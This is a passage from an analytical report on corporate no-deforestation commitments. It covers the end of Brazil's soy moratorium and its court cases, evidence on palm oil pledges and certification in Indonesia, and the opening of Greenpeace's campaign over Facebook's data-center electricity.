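Abiove's statement referred to the need for legal certainty. Maurício Voivodic, the head of WWF-Brazil, said the companies had left to keep their tax subsidies, and the timing supports him. Abiove was still fighting the tax law in court, which suggests it would have preferred to keep both the moratorium and the subsidies. But it had another reason to continue the case, since a favorable ruling could end the cartel investigation and the claims for compensation.

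At least one trader had started to loosen its rules before CADE's order. In April 2025, Brasil de Fato reported that Cargill had moved the cut-off date in its own policy from 2008 to 2020, the year used in the EU's deforestation law. Cargill could then buy soy from land that the moratorium excluded.

Anec did not withdraw in January, but 13 of its 24 members also belonged to Abiove. André Lima, the environment ministry's secretary for deforestation control, considered the agreement over because one side had left.

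### The Supreme Court ruling

The Court began hearing the case in March 2026, then paused to let growers, traders and environmental groups look for a settlement. They failed to agree, and on 12 August the Court ruled on the laws of Mato Grosso and Rondônia together.

Eight of the nine justices who voted upheld the tax laws. Dino argued that a state may attach conditions to its tax benefits and that companies may still buy as selectively as they like. Only the Court's president, Edson Fachin, disagreed, saying that governments could not use taxes to punish companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires, according to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*.

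The Court also held, by six votes to three, that the moratorium itself was constitutional, and it ordered an end to the lawsuits and the CADE case. Agência Brasil's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* (2026) lists Fachin among the six. The other three justices wanted CADE to judge the agreement. One of them, Dias Toffoli, said he personally considered it a cartel. The Court set one limit on the states by ruling that a company cannot lose its benefits until the following year or until 90 days have passed, depending on the case, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *STF valida moratória da soja e mantém restrições estaduais*.

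A Greenpeace Brazil lawyer saw a contradiction in the court praising the moratorium while upholding laws that weaken it. The two holdings are legally compatible, but together they let companies make a promise that states may then penalize. Tocantins and Maranhão have passed similar laws, and Pará and Goiás have bills pending. Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense, and Aprosoja-MT promised to fight any agreement that recreated it, according to Associated Press' *Court deals major blow to Amazon soy moratorium* (2026).

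CADE dismissed its case in September without deciding whether the moratorium had broken competition law. Aprosoja-MT objected that some of the traders' conduct deserved a separate investigation. On 7 October CADE's tribunal rejected the objection unanimously, closed the case for good and fined the association R$250,000 for trying to delay the outcome. A week later a federal court suspended collection of the fine, but the case remains closed.

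In June 2026 the Office of the United States Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law as evidence that Brazilian states were discouraging companies from protecting forests, and so giving Brazilian producers an unfair advantage. This finding helped to justify a proposed 25% tariff on Brazil, according to Rausch and colleagues.

### The growers' case

Growers' main complaint is that a group of companies made the rules, refusing soy from land that the Forest Code had let farmers clear. Famato, Mato Grosso's farm federation, said that private agreements could not override Brazilian law. Its legal manager, Rodrigo Bressane, accepts that a company may choose its own suppliers. He objects when companies with a large share of the market adopt the same condition together, because it then works as a general rule that farmers had little part in writing (AgriBrasilis, *Soy Moratorium Restricts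 Market Access for Those Complying With the Forest Code*, 2026).

Aprosoja Brasil, the national growers' association, says that small and medium producers who obeyed the law lost income and received no compensation. Mato Grosso defended its law as a way to reduce regional inequality. According to Dino's summary in his vote, the state argued that the moratorium made local produce less competitive and hurt municipalities in a part of Brazil with low human development.

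Rausch and colleagues reply that the moratorium cost soy farmers very little, citing their findings on prices and spare farmland. In its own assessment, Abiove also found that 97% of the clearing on the blocked properties had no authorization. If that figure is right, the moratorium mostly punished clearing that was already illegal.

By other estimates, growers have somewhat more reason to complain. Rajão and colleagues estimated that soy farms could apply to clear 835,000 hectares of forest, about 14 times Rausch and colleagues' figure of 60,000, though the two groups may have counted different land. But the Forest Code also requires the same farms, as a group, to restore 4.7 million hectares of missing forest or make it up elsewhere, which is much more than they may clear.

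Rausch and colleagues also count 9.1 million hectares of forest suitable for soy that private owners could still clear legally, most of it apparently outside existing soy farms. This is consistent with their suspicion that opposition to the moratorium came partly from people hoping to profit from new farmland. But it also means that the moratorium made a lot of legally usable land less valuable to its owners. Protecting the forest may have justified that loss, but the prices paid to existing soy farmers wouldn't reflect it.

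The researchers answer less directly on regional development. They again cite the low cost to farmers, and evidence that soy benefits local people unevenly while others bear its environmental and social costs. They also warn that losing more forest could reduce the rainfall soy depends on. None of this evidence measures what happened to incomes in the poorer municipalities.

Rausch and colleagues want Brazil to enforce its Forest Code better, but they doubt that enforcement could replace the moratorium, even if most of the clearing was illegal anyway. A farmer who clears more forest than the Code allows can often bring his farm back into compliance later and sell his crop. The moratorium was a stronger deterrent because land cleared after July 2008 stayed ineligible indefinitely.

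### Forecasts of the extra clearing

Rausch and colleagues estimate that ending the moratorium will cause an additional 1.4 million hectares of Amazon deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. They projected forward the earlier finding that the moratorium had lowered annual clearing rates, comparing a future without the moratorium to one in which it continues. The estimate covers private land near roads or grain stores, where farmers are most likely to clear forest for soy, one of the researchers told Bouças. The extra clearing would release about 745 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly what Canada emits in a year.

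The forecast assumes that an effect measured between 2006 and 2016 will run in reverse at about the same strength. The reversal may be weaker, since traders have kept some of their own commitments and EU law will restrict some purchases. But the forecast leaves out Brazil's growing biofuel industry, which could increase demand for land. It also counts only Amazon forest. Some of the extra clearing there will probably replace clearing elsewhere, just as the moratorium pushed some clearing out of the Amazon. If this leakage matched the rate of about 56% that Villoria and colleagues estimated, the net loss worldwide would be closer to 600,000 hectares.

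The Amazon Environmental Research Institute (IPAM), a Brazilian nonprofit, produced the other widely reported forecast, that deforestation could rise by up to 30% by 2045. AP described the study as preliminary, and Lima disputed it because he did not know its assumptions, such as whether it accounted for companies' own commitments or foreign import rules.

Press reports also differ on whether the 30% is a rise in deforestation or in the cumulative total, which would be a much larger area if it includes everything cleared in past decades. The first reading is easier to compare with the other forecast. The 1.4 million hectares are about 17% of what Brazil's Amazon lost in the past decade, so 30% would be about 2.5 million hectares over ten years. That is above the top of Rausch and colleagues' range, although IPAM's figure is an upper limit and theirs is a central estimate.

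Both forecasts come from people with a stake in the moratorium. IPAM was a member of the agreement, and so were Greenpeace and WWF, which contributed staff and money to the paper by Rausch and colleagues. But the forecast by Rausch and colleagues deserves more weight than IPAM's preliminary figure, because they published their data and code and started from an effect that others can check against satellite records.

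So far deforestation has continued to fall. Government satellite alerts for the Amazon dropped by 37.5% between August 2025 and May 2026, according to Aprosoja Brasil, and were at their lowest in a decade for the first half of the year. Growers told the Supreme Court that the predicted rise had not happened. Abiove, whose members had just left the moratorium, replied that the fall confirmed the agreement's lasting benefits.

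Neither side can conclude much from these numbers. The alerts count clearing for every purpose, and five of the ten months came before the traders left. The forecast also compares clearing with what it would have been under the moratorium, so it could be right even if stricter law enforcement reduces total deforestation. Lima expected soy to increase legal clearing, which now makes up 10% to 15% of the total, but thought overall deforestation could keep falling, only more slowly. Voivodic says the price of forested land has already jumped because buyers expect to grow soy there. If sales records confirmed this, land prices would show the effect of losing the moratorium sooner than the alerts.

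### What the traders still promise

Abiove says that its members will keep the expertise they gained from monitoring and will each meet the strict demands of foreign markets on their own. Most of the departing companies still have public commitments to reduce deforestation in their supply chains, and Brazilian law still forbids them to buy soy from illegally cleared land.

These promises are weaker than the moratorium because each company now chooses its own cut-off date and checks. A trader could send soy from old farmland to European customers and sell soy from newly cleared land to others, so a farmer who clears forest might lose no buyers. Many companies further down the supply chain had relied on the moratorium to carry out their own commitments, according to Rajão and colleagues, and will now need another way to check their soy.

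Agência Brasil describes the Mato Grosso law as applying to companies that join agreements limiting farm expansion, while Mongabay describes it as applying to any company whose environmental criteria go beyond Brazilian law. If Mongabay's description is correct, a trader could also lose its tax benefits for keeping a strict policy of its own.

The soy industry favors stronger enforcement of the Forest Code instead. Federal prosecutors already run such a scheme, the Green Grains Protocol, in the state of Pará. Companies check their own purchases against a common standard and hire auditors to examine a sample, but the scheme targets illegal production and does not restrict legal clearing. Rausch and colleagues would prefer one set of rules for the whole industry, perhaps using a public list of farms with no deforestation since 2008, which a 2023 decree allows the environment ministry to publish.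 Traders would face less risk of a cartel complaint if the government drew up the list, but any trader that used it to refuse legally grown soy could still lose its tax benefits.

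## Greenpeace's palm oil campaigns and the no-deforestation policies that followed

Palm oil companies mostly made their no-deforestation promises individually, each with its own policy and checks. Brazil's soy traders are now in much the same position, so palm oil gives some idea of what separate company policies can achieve.

Palm oil comes from the fruit of a tropical palm, and manufacturers use it in cooking oil, packaged food, soap, cosmetics and biodiesel. Indonesia, the largest producer, lost about 117,000 hectares of forest a year to oil palm between 1995 and 2015, roughly a quarter of its deforestation, according to Grabs and Garrett (2023) in *Goal-Based Private Sustainability Governance and Its Paradoxes*. In 2008 and 2009, large plantations alone accounted for about 40% of deforestation there.

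### The campaigns against Unilever and Nestlé

In April 2008 Greenpeace published evidence that Unilever's suppliers were clearing orangutan habitat and peatland. Unilever, the maker of Dove soap, was the world's largest palm oil buyer and used about 4% of global output. It also headed the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), an industry body that certifies plantations. Greenpeace (2008) noted that no certified palm oil was on the market yet.

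Activists dressed as orangutans protested at Unilever's offices in several countries. Six of them climbed its Dutch headquarters in Rotterdam to hang a banner, according to Swarthmore College. A video attacking the Dove brand also spread quickly online. About a week after the protests, on 1 May, Unilever's chief executive, Patrick Cescau, backed Greenpeace's call for a moratorium on clearing forest for palm oil and set a target of buying only sustainable palm oil by 2015. According to Greenpeace's *Public pressure for Indonesia's forests works, Ask Unilever* (2009), the company then agreed to recruit other companies, put pressure on its suppliers and lobby the Indonesian government.

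Unilever's promise to argue for a moratorium did not commit it to stop buying from any supplier. It still had a contract with Sinar Mas, an Indonesian conglomerate whose palm oil arm, Golden Agri-Resources, was the second-largest palm oil company in the world. Unilever dropped the €30 million contract in December 2009, after another Greenpeace report on the supplier's forest clearing, according to Scoop's *Giant Indonesian Palm Oil Company Announces plan*.

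In March 2010, Greenpeace turned to Nestlé and demanded that it stop using palm oil, pulp and paper from businesses destroying Indonesia's rainforest, naming Sinar Mas as the worst of them. Its video showed an office worker opening a KitKat and biting into an orangutan's finger. Nestlé got the video taken off YouTube, but many people had already seen it, and protesters filled the company's Facebook page with lists of products to boycott.

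Nestlé had promised only to meet the standards of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO). According to Wootliff (2010), in *Greenpeace victory is a good lesson for oil palm sector and govt*, Sinar Mas was also active in the RSPO, and Nestlé argued that it could buy from any supplier that followed the RSPO's rules.

On 17 May 2010, two months after the campaign began, Nestlé gave in and agreed to exclude suppliers that own or manage "high risk plantations or farms linked to deforestation", according to Greenpeace's *Kit Kat maker drops suppliers who wreck orang-utan habitat* (2010). The Forest Trust, a Geneva nonprofit that is now the Earthworm Foundation, would help Nestlé identify these suppliers.

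This promise was much stronger than Unilever's. It applied to the whole company that did the clearing, so a grower with one bad plantation could lose Nestlé's business for all of its oil. Most of the pledges that Jopke and Schoneveld later examined did not do this. Nestlé also stopped treating RSPO membership as proof of good conduct.

### What Sinar Mas did

Kraft and Mars also dropped their contracts that spring. Golden Agri published an audit of its practices in August, with mixed results, and Burger King dropped the company in September because of the findings. HSBC removed Sinar Mas from its investment funds, according to Greenpeace.

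On 9 February 2011 Golden Agri adopted a forest policy that it had worked out with The Forest Trust. The company promised to protect peatland and forests that store a lot of carbon or hold many species (Earthworm Foundation, *The world's second largest palm oil company announces new conservation policy*, 2011). It could still clear forest of lower conservation value (Harvey, *Palm Oil Giant Vows To Spare Most Valuable Indonesian Rainforest*, 2011).

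Nestlé then resumed buying palm oil from SMART in September 2011, according to Reuters' *Indonesia's SMART Says Nestle Resumes Palm Oil Buys* (2011). Unilever followed a month later, according to Reuters' *Unilever resumes palm oil purchases from Indonesia's Sinar Mas* (2011). Nestlé had not bought from the company for about 16 months, and Unilever for about 22.

The Forest Trust said that its work with Nestlé had brought Golden Agri into negotiations. The group had an interest in claiming credit, but the order of events supports its account, since the supplier lost customers, changed its policy and then got them back. The money at stake was modest. SupplyChainBrain described Golden Agri as a $2.3 billion company, and the Unilever contract was worth perhaps 2% of that. The company probably worried more about losing other customers or banks.

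A new policy at one supplier did little to slow deforestation in Indonesia. Fortune (2014) judged that a decade of campaigns had made little progress in stopping deforestation, and noted that Indonesia had overtaken Brazil in 2012 as the country losing the most forest.

### Traders adopt NDPE policies

Campaigners also pressured the traders and refiners between growers and brands, as Forest Heroes did with Wilmar. Cargill and other companies strengthened their pledges in 2013 and 2014. Most large companies adopted policies between 2013 and 2016, usually under the name "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE). "No exploitation" refers to the treatment of workers and local communities.

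By 2020, companies with no-deforestation commitments owned roughly 83% of the palm oil refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia. That share is close to the 90% of Amazon soy that the moratorium's signatories bought, so palm growers should have faced a similar threat.

The policies work in four steps, according to Grabs and Garrett, who interviewed growers, traders, manufacturers and campaigners between 2019 and 2021. A company traces its oil back to the mills and plantations that produced it. It explains its rules to those suppliers and monitors their land by satellite for deforestation. When it finds a clearing, it opens a case against the supplier and can settle the case by getting the supplier to change or by ending the contract.

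On average, companies resolved only 30% to 50% of their cases, and many stayed open for years. Companies have been reluctant to end contracts, partly because Indonesia has had more refining capacity than oil to fill it since about 2015. A refinery loses money when it runs below capacity, and a refiner that drops a large supplier may not replace the oil for years. Buyers also lose their influence over a grower once they stop buying, and some interviewees thought it better to keep the contract and argue.

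A suspended grower can often sell to another refiner, and can look for one that asks for less compensation for the cleared forest. The soy traders avoided this problem by sharing one blacklist. Palm oil refiners rarely suspend a supplier together, partly because they compete for the same oil and partly because they fear competition law. Indonesian state agencies have threatened to use that law against companies that cooperate on NDPE, much as Brazil's competition authority did with the soy traders. The separate policies have therefore given palm oil companies less protection from competition law than one might expect, and less power over growers.

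State officials have also made the work harder by warning growers not to share maps of their concessions, which buyers need to match a clearing to a supplier. Several of the people Grabs and Garrett interviewed said that companies with NDPE policies had themselves lobbied for such restrictions. The interviewees were anonymous, and their word alone is weak evidence for such a serious accusation.

One large consumer goods company announced that it had reached zero deforestation after cutting its suppliers from more than 1,000 mills to just over 100. It kept mills whose surrounding land had been cleared of forest before the cut-off date. Campaigners criticized it for abandoning small farmers. The company also kept its promise without necessarily changing what any grower did, because its remaining suppliers had little forest left to clear and the others could sell elsewhere.

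Even so, most people in the industry thought the policies had worked on large plantations. A representative of a big palm oil company told Grabs and Garrett that clearing new forest was "essentially committing commercial suicide", because buyers would blacklist the grower at once. Clearing by large plantations had fallen steeply since 2012, which seemed to support the industry's view.

### Measuring the effect of the pledges

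Grabs and Garrett later tested this belief with Stigler, Heilmayr and others in the 2026 study, which used satellite data to compare concessions covered by a pledge with those that weren't. The hardest part was working out which of the 2,644 concessions a pledge applied to.

The researchers counted a company as having a pledge only if its commitment covered all of its suppliers. They put companies that published no information in a separate category, since they might have had a pledge. They then used records from Trase, a project that maps commodity supply chains, to connect companies with mills and mills with concessions. When a mill sold to several companies, or a concession supplied several mills, they used the most common status among the links. They could connect only 56% of the concessions to any mill.

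They then sorted the concessions in two ways, by whether the company that owned the mill had a pledge and by whether the refiners that bought most of its oil had one. For each concession they measured how much dense natural forest had gone to industrial oil palm each year, as a percentage of the forest still standing. They left out concessions that had no forest in 2000, among others, and obtained these averages:

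| Concessions sorted by | Pledge? | Number | Annual clearing, 2001–2012 | Annual clearing, 2018–2020 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the mill | Yes | 328 | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.63 |
| Owner of the mill | No | 164 | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.50 |
| Mill's main refiners | Yes | 204 | 8.42% | 0.42% | −8.00 |
| Mill's main refiners | No | 27 | 9.56% | 1.06% | −8.50 |

For the mill owners, if the pledged concessions had improved only as much as the others, their rate would have fallen to 0.60%. It fell to 0.48%, so the estimated effect is about 0.12 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.67. A company that compared only its own suppliers before and after would have claimed an effect more than 50 times as large.

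Compliance was high. In 2018–2020, about 3% of the concessions covered by pledges were still losing more than 1% of their original forest each year. All the covered concessions together lost about 7,000 hectares over the three years.

The refiners' figures are more relevant to a buyers' pledge, because a refiner usually has no control over a mill except as a customer. The estimate for refiners is +0.49 points, which would mean that pledged concessions did slightly worse, but the standard error is 1.44. One group has only 27 concessions, so a few unusual plantations could change the result, and the two groups' trends already differed before 2012.

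The links between refiners and mills were also unstable. A refiner bought from 138 mills a year on average, and a typical mill sold to about two refiners. Only 47% of these links lasted from one year to the next, compared with 96% of links between mills and their owners. A quarter of the refiner-mill links appeared in only one of the three years.

This turnover matters because Trase's records covered only 2018 to 2020. Suppose a grower sold to a pledged refiner in 2015, stopped clearing to keep that customer, and had moved to a buyer without a pledge by 2018. The researchers would have placed her in the group without a pledge and counted her restraint as something that happened without one. This mistake is much less likely when they sort by mill owner, so they trust that version more.

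### Why clearing fell in both groups

Stigler and colleagues suggest that the growers were running out of forest. By 2012, concessions with a pledge had lost half of the forest they had in 2000, and forest covered only 11% of their area on average. Concessions without a pledge had lost 54%, and forest covered 10% of their area.

This explains why few hectares were at stake, but it explains the falling rate less directly. The rate is a share of the remaining forest, so it can stay high even when little forest is left. It would fall only if the remaining forest was also harder or less profitable to plant. That is plausible, since companies usually plant the best land first, but the study did not measure it.

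Palm oil was also cheaper in 2018–2020 than its 2001–2012 average. New plantations take years to pay for themselves, and other researchers have found that clearing in Indonesia follows the price. But prices began to climb in 2021, and clearing did not rise the year after. Grabs and Garrett cite an analysis that put palm-driven deforestation in 2021 at its lowest level in 20 years. Growers may have needed more time to hire workers and raise seedlings, or something other than the price may have limited clearing.

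Government policy is a third possible explanation for the decline in deforestation. Indonesia stopped granting new concessions in primary forest and peatland in 2011, banned the clearing of deep peat in 2016 and suspended new oil palm permits from 2018 to 2021. The study's lead researchers give these measures much of the credit in UC Santa Barbara's *Declines in deforestation aren't driven by corporate sustainability pledges*, but the paper itself is more cautious. Critics found loopholes and weak enforcement, and earlier studies doubted that the 2011 measure saved much forest. The suspensions also applied only to new concessions, and every concession in the study already existed, so only the peat ban could have restrained those growers directly.

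None of the three explanations is proven. The comparison gives good reason to think that something other than the mill owners' pledges lowered clearing, but it does not show what.

### What the comparison could have missed

The pledges may also have led growers outside them to clear less forest, either because those growers expected to need a pledged buyer soon or because campaign groups were watching the whole industry. If so, the estimate understates the effect.

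The study's coverage figures make this a serious possibility. Far more concessions supplied refiners with pledges than had a mill owner with one, so many concessions counted as having no pledge in the main test must have been selling to refiners that had one. The estimate of −0.12 points measures what a mill owner's pledge added when most refiners already had a policy, and it cannot show what would have happened if nobody had made a pledge.

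The researchers checked for this problem. They repeated the analysis, comparing only against concessions that had no pledge under either measure, and again found no effect, but that group must have been very small. They also tried comparing against concessions they could not link to any company. Some of those comparisons showed a large effect, but in each of them the two groups' trends had already differed before the pledges, so the researchers gave them little weight. Where the earlier trends matched, the effect was small.

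Apart from spillovers, the main test was limited by how little forest was being cleared. By 2018 even the growers without a pledge were clearing only 0.62% a year. If the pledged growers had stopped completely, the estimate would have been about −0.6 points, still less than one standard error. The test could therefore hardly have distinguished a fully effective pledge from one with no effect in those three years. The pledged concessions did clear a fifth less than expected, but this was a small amount of forest, since it was a fifth of only 0.60%.

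In a more informative check, the researchers treated 2013 to 2020 as the pledge period, which includes years when there was more clearing to prevent. Most of their additional tests agreed with the main result. But companies were still putting their policies into practice for much of that time, so a weak effect would be unsurprising.

The estimate could also be biased in the pledges' favor. If companies with pledges dropped the concessions that were clearing forest and kept those that weren't, their remaining suppliers would look better even if no grower had changed its practices. The estimate is close to zero despite this possible bias.

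This is strong evidence against the claim that companies with pledges caused the large fall in clearing in their own supply chains, since companies without pledges saw the same fall. Whether 83% coverage changed the whole industry's conduct is harder to tell from this evidence, because an industry-wide change would leave almost no unaffected companies for comparison. The researchers advise companies to keep their pledges and campaigners to keep up the pressure. They expect a pledge to matter most when prices rise or the government relaxes its rules, as happened in Brazil after 2012, but their data cover no such period.

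### Trase's more favorable figures

Four years earlier, Trase had published data that seemed to support the pledges. Palm oil from exporters with a zero-deforestation commitment carried 70% of the deforestation risk per tonne of their competitors' oil, according to *Palm oil deforestation falls in Indonesia* (2022), a press release from the Stockholm Environment Institute, which helps run Trase. Robert Heilmayr, who led that work and also worked on the 2026 study, called it the first clear evidence of a link between pledges and lower risk.

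Both results can be right. Trase compared exporters in 2018–2020 but did not check whether the same difference existed before the pledges. Its risk measure adds up past deforestation on land that now produces palm oil, so an exporter that buys from old plantations scores well even if none of its growers ever changed their plans. Companies with long-established plantations may also have found it easier to make a pledge.

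SEI said in its release that the greatest declines had occurred in supply chains with commitments, which goes beyond what this comparison shows. In the later study, concessions whose mill owner had made a pledge improved by only 0.12 points more than the rest, and those whose refiners had made one improved by less than the rest.

According to Trase, China, India and Indonesia itself were the largest markets for the oil, and a tonne sold there carried 2.4 times as much deforestation risk as a tonne sold to the European Union. The four biggest exporters' share of the trade fell from 68% in 2015 to 59% in 2020, while smaller traders, which often lacked strong commitments, grew fastest. Some of the fastest-growing companies had adopted a pledge but published no report in 2020 on where their oil came from. If this continues, pledges covering 83% of refining capacity will do less to limit deforestation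 than they did.

### Certification

Many companies use RSPO certification to carry out their pledges. An auditor checks a mill and the plantations that supply it against the RSPO's standard, and buyers can choose certified oil. From November 2005 the standard prohibited new plantings on primary forest and on land of high conservation value, but growers could still clear other forest. The RSPO added a zero-deforestation rule only in 2018.

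Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (2018), studied 2,331 Indonesian plantations from 2001 to 2015, 163 of which had completed or begun certification. They matched those 163 with uncertified plantations with similar characteristics and similar clearing rates through 2008, then compared how the two groups changed.

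Certification reduced clearing by a third, from an expected 9.8% of remaining forest a year to 6.6%. This saved only 21 square kilometers of forest by 2015, compared with the 18,000 that Heilmayr's other team attributed to the first decade of the soy moratorium.

The saving was small because the certified plantations had so little forest left. On average, their owners had begun planting in 1993. In 2000, forest covered 12% of their area, compared with 36% in uncertified plantations, and by 2015 they held less than 1% of the forest remaining in Indonesian oil palm plantations. This was partly because of the rules. A company needs a working mill before it can certify, so it must already have planted a good deal of land. Most companies also certified their oldest plantations first. Indonesian law requires companies to use the farmland they lease, so a grower that keeps forest on it may risk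 losing the permit, although one campaigner told Grabs and Garrett that the government would not enforce this rule.

Some growers may also have cleared land early to get ahead of the rules. When Carlson and colleagues matched plantations using only data up to 2003, before the RSPO existed, those that later sought certification had, four to eight years beforehand, cleared 36% more than similar plantations. With this matching, the later reduction in clearing shrank to 20% and was no longer statistically significant. These companies may have been rushing, or they may have been at the stage when a new plantation clears most of its land. The soy moratorium had less of this problem because it surprised farmers.

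Certification had no measurable effect on clearing in peat forest. Fires were rarer on certified plantations, but the difference had appeared years before certification, so the researchers did not attribute it to the RSPO.

These results fit the idea that pledges make more difference when growers are clearing a lot of forest. Carlson and colleagues found an effect when uncertified plantations were losing nearly a tenth of their forest a year, and Stigler and colleagues found none once all growers were losing less than 1%. But the two teams overlap and share some of their data, so their results are weaker evidence than results from independent groups would be.

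Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, then studied how certification affected forest outside the certified plantations in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. They laid a grid over all the land within 82 kilometers of a palm oil mill, since growers must get their fruit to a mill nearby. For each uncertified forested point, they calculated how much of the local milling capacity was certified and how much of the owner's other land was. They then estimated whether points with more exposure to certification lost their forest sooner, and simulated what would have happened without certification.

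The answer depended on how the government had zoned the land. Most of Indonesia belongs to the forest estate, where growing oil palm is largely illegal. The rest is open to farming, although much of it still has trees. The simulations gave these effects by 2016:

| Where | Forest saved (km²) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Inside certified plantations | 28 | 19 to 37 |
| Outside them, in the forest estate | 49 | 7 to 141 |
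| Outside them, on land open to farming | −46 | −72 to −18 |
| Outside them, both zones | 7 | −51 to 97 |

The researchers think certified mills began asking small farmers to prove that their fruit came from legal land. Farmers who could not prove it had less reason to clear the forest estate, and some cleared land in the farming zone instead. Certification therefore helped enforce the government's zoning while moving some clearing to places where it was legal. A buyer who cares about forests would count that shift as leakage, but an Indonesian official might count it as success.

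Certification saved about 52 square kilometers of forest in total, inside and outside the certified plantations. Each figure is the median of 1,000 simulations, so the separate figures do not sum to the total. In about a fifth of the simulations, certification caused a net loss of forest. Kalimantan's concessions lost 14,432 square kilometers of forest over the same years, and even the researchers' highest estimate of the saving was under 2% of that.

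### Small farmers

Concessions cover only part of the industry. Small farmers manage about six million hectares and grow a third of Indonesia's palm oil, according to Trase's *Zero-deforestation commitments failing to reach smallholder farmers in Indonesia's palm oil industry*. Many of the people Grabs and Garrett interviewed had become worried about clearing outside concessions, although individual clearings there were still much smaller than the old plantation projects.

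The concession study appears to have left out much of the clearing for Indonesian palm oil. The pledged concessions lost about 7,000 hectares of forest in 2018–2020, while SEI's figure for all Indonesian palm oil in the same period is about 136,000 hectares. The comparison is rough, because the two counts define forest differently and some of the gap belongs to concessions that Stigler and colleagues could not trace. Even so, pledged plantations evidently accounted for only a small part of the clearing that continued.

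In *Limited reach of zero-deforestation commitments to Indonesian oil palm smallholders*, Chandra, Grabs and colleagues (2026) studied whether the pledges had reached these farmers. They surveyed 1,541 farm households in the provinces of Aceh and South Sumatra and interviewed 53 people along the supply chain.

Only 23% of the farmers sold directly to a mill. The others sold to middlemen, and 42% of all the farmers did not know which mill processed their fruit. None of the independent farmers had heard of the NDPE rules against planting on peat or in the forest estate. Farmers who worked with a company through a cooperative knew a little more. The middlemen, who might have passed the rules on, mostly did not know them either.

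A threat to stop buying cannot influence farmers who have never heard of it. The farmers also had no reward for complying, since those who sold to mills with a pledge did not get significantly higher prices. These mills gave more training than others, but it covered pruning and planting and included little about forests.

The pledges also had no visible effect on forest loss. Villages in areas where pledged mills bought fruit had lost less forest before 2019 than villages elsewhere. Clearing in those villages rose slightly after 2020, and over the whole period the two groups did not differ significantly. This analysis compares places without the before-and-after test that Stigler and colleagues used, so it cannot rule out a small effect. A large effect would be surprising, since so few farmers knew the rules.

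Many had feared that companies would shut out small farmers to keep their pledges, but the survey found that they had not. Companies generally bought from anyone when their mills had room, which was good for the farmers' incomes but also meant that the companies were hardly checking where the fruit came from.

Companies can do little about some of the landowners classed as small farmers. The legal limit for a small farm is 25 hectares, but retired officials, military officers and other wealthy absentee owners control hundreds or thousands of hectares, sometimes under relatives' names. Several interviewees told Grabs and Garrett that these owners probably cause more of the clearing outside concessions than family farmers do. A company that exposes them risks trouble with powerful people where it operates. One company representative said that dealing with them was not a top priority.

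Trase recommends that companies pay more for fruit from farms that clear no forest, and that they communicate their rules through middlemen and cooperatives. Both measures would cost money that competitors without a pledge don't have to spend. Indonesia's mills can already process more fruit than farms supply, so a farmer who finds one buyer too strict can usually sell to another. Only about 10% of the country's palm oil goes to the European Union, where customers ask the most questions about deforestation.

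## Greenpeace's campaigns on the electricity used by data centers

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for online services. A company that runs one can't change electricity suppliers as easily as an Indonesian palm farmer can change mills. In much of the United States, only one utility may sell electricity in a given area, so the company can't switch once it has built there.

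A technology company is also much closer to its electricity supplier than McDonald's was to a soy farmer. Facebook bought power directly from utilities, while soy had to be traced through traders and mills. But a grid mixes the power from all its plants, so a customer can't refuse the part that comes from coal. In North Carolina, the utility Duke Energy needed the state regulator's approval to sell customers power from a particular source, according to UNC School of Government's *Can Environmental Regulation Promote Economic Development?* (2013).

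Data centers also made up a small share of electricity demand. They used a little over 2% of US electricity in 2011, according to Greenpeace, whereas the soy moratorium's signatories bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy crop. But a new data center can bring a utility years of steady sales, and a company that hasn't yet chosen a site can ask what each utility would offer. Buyers therefore had the most influence when they were about to build or expand.

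### The Facebook campaign

Greenpeace began its "Unfriend Coal" campaign in February 2010, just after Facebook announced a new data center in Prineville, Oregon. The local utility, Pacific Power, got 63% of its energy from coal. Facebook had designed the building to waste very little power, and the journalist Sayer reported that the whole site used only about 7% more energy than its computers did. This efficiency did not change the source of the power, however.

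Campaigners wanted Facebook to use clean energy, argue for it publicly and choose its sites more carefully. They ran much of the campaign on Facebook. More than 700,000 users joined, and supporters set a Guinness record for the most comments in 24 hours. Greenpeace says it also flew an airship over the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Facebook said little in reply.

In October 2011 Facebook announced a data center in Luleå, in northern Sweden, that would run on hydroelectric power and use the cold air for cooling. It made no promise then about its other sites. On 15 December, 22 months after the campaign began, the two sides announced a settlement. Trellis' *Facebook Ends Greenpeace Campaign with Major Green Commitments* lists the terms:

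| Party | Promise |
|---|---|
| Facebook | A siting policy that states a preference for access to clean and renewable energy |
| Facebook | Continued research into energy efficiency, shared through its Open Compute Project |
| Facebook | Continued research into clean energy for future data centers |
| Facebook | A dialogue with its utilities about increasing the supply of clean energy |
| Greenpeace | Support for the Open Compute Project, and public recognition for companies that share efficient designs |
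| Greenpeace | Encouraging utilities to let customers see their own energy data |
| Both | Facebook features that help people save energy, and work with other large users to develop new clean energy instead of coal |

Facebook also announced a goal of running all its operations on clean and renewable energy, but set no date for it. Greenpeace ended the campaign the same day, according to Common Dreams' *Facebook Commits to Clean Energy Future* (2011).

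Trellis judged that Greenpeace had clearly won. Eco-Business' *Greenpeace declares victory over Facebook data centers* described the agreement as short on measurable goals and partly made up of things Facebook was already doing. It rated the policy on where to build data centers as the most substantial promise, but that policy only stated a preference, so Facebook could have followed it and still built on a coal-heavy grid. Nestlé had promised the year before to drop suppliers that cleared forest, whereas Facebook promised only to talk with its existing utilities.

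Greenpeace did get a public goal from Facebook that it could press other companies to match, and it immediately named Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Twitter. Facebook's data center in Luleå has remained a small part of the company's business. It used 529 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Hållbarhetsredovisning* (2026), or about 2% of the company's total.

### How Greenpeace graded the companies

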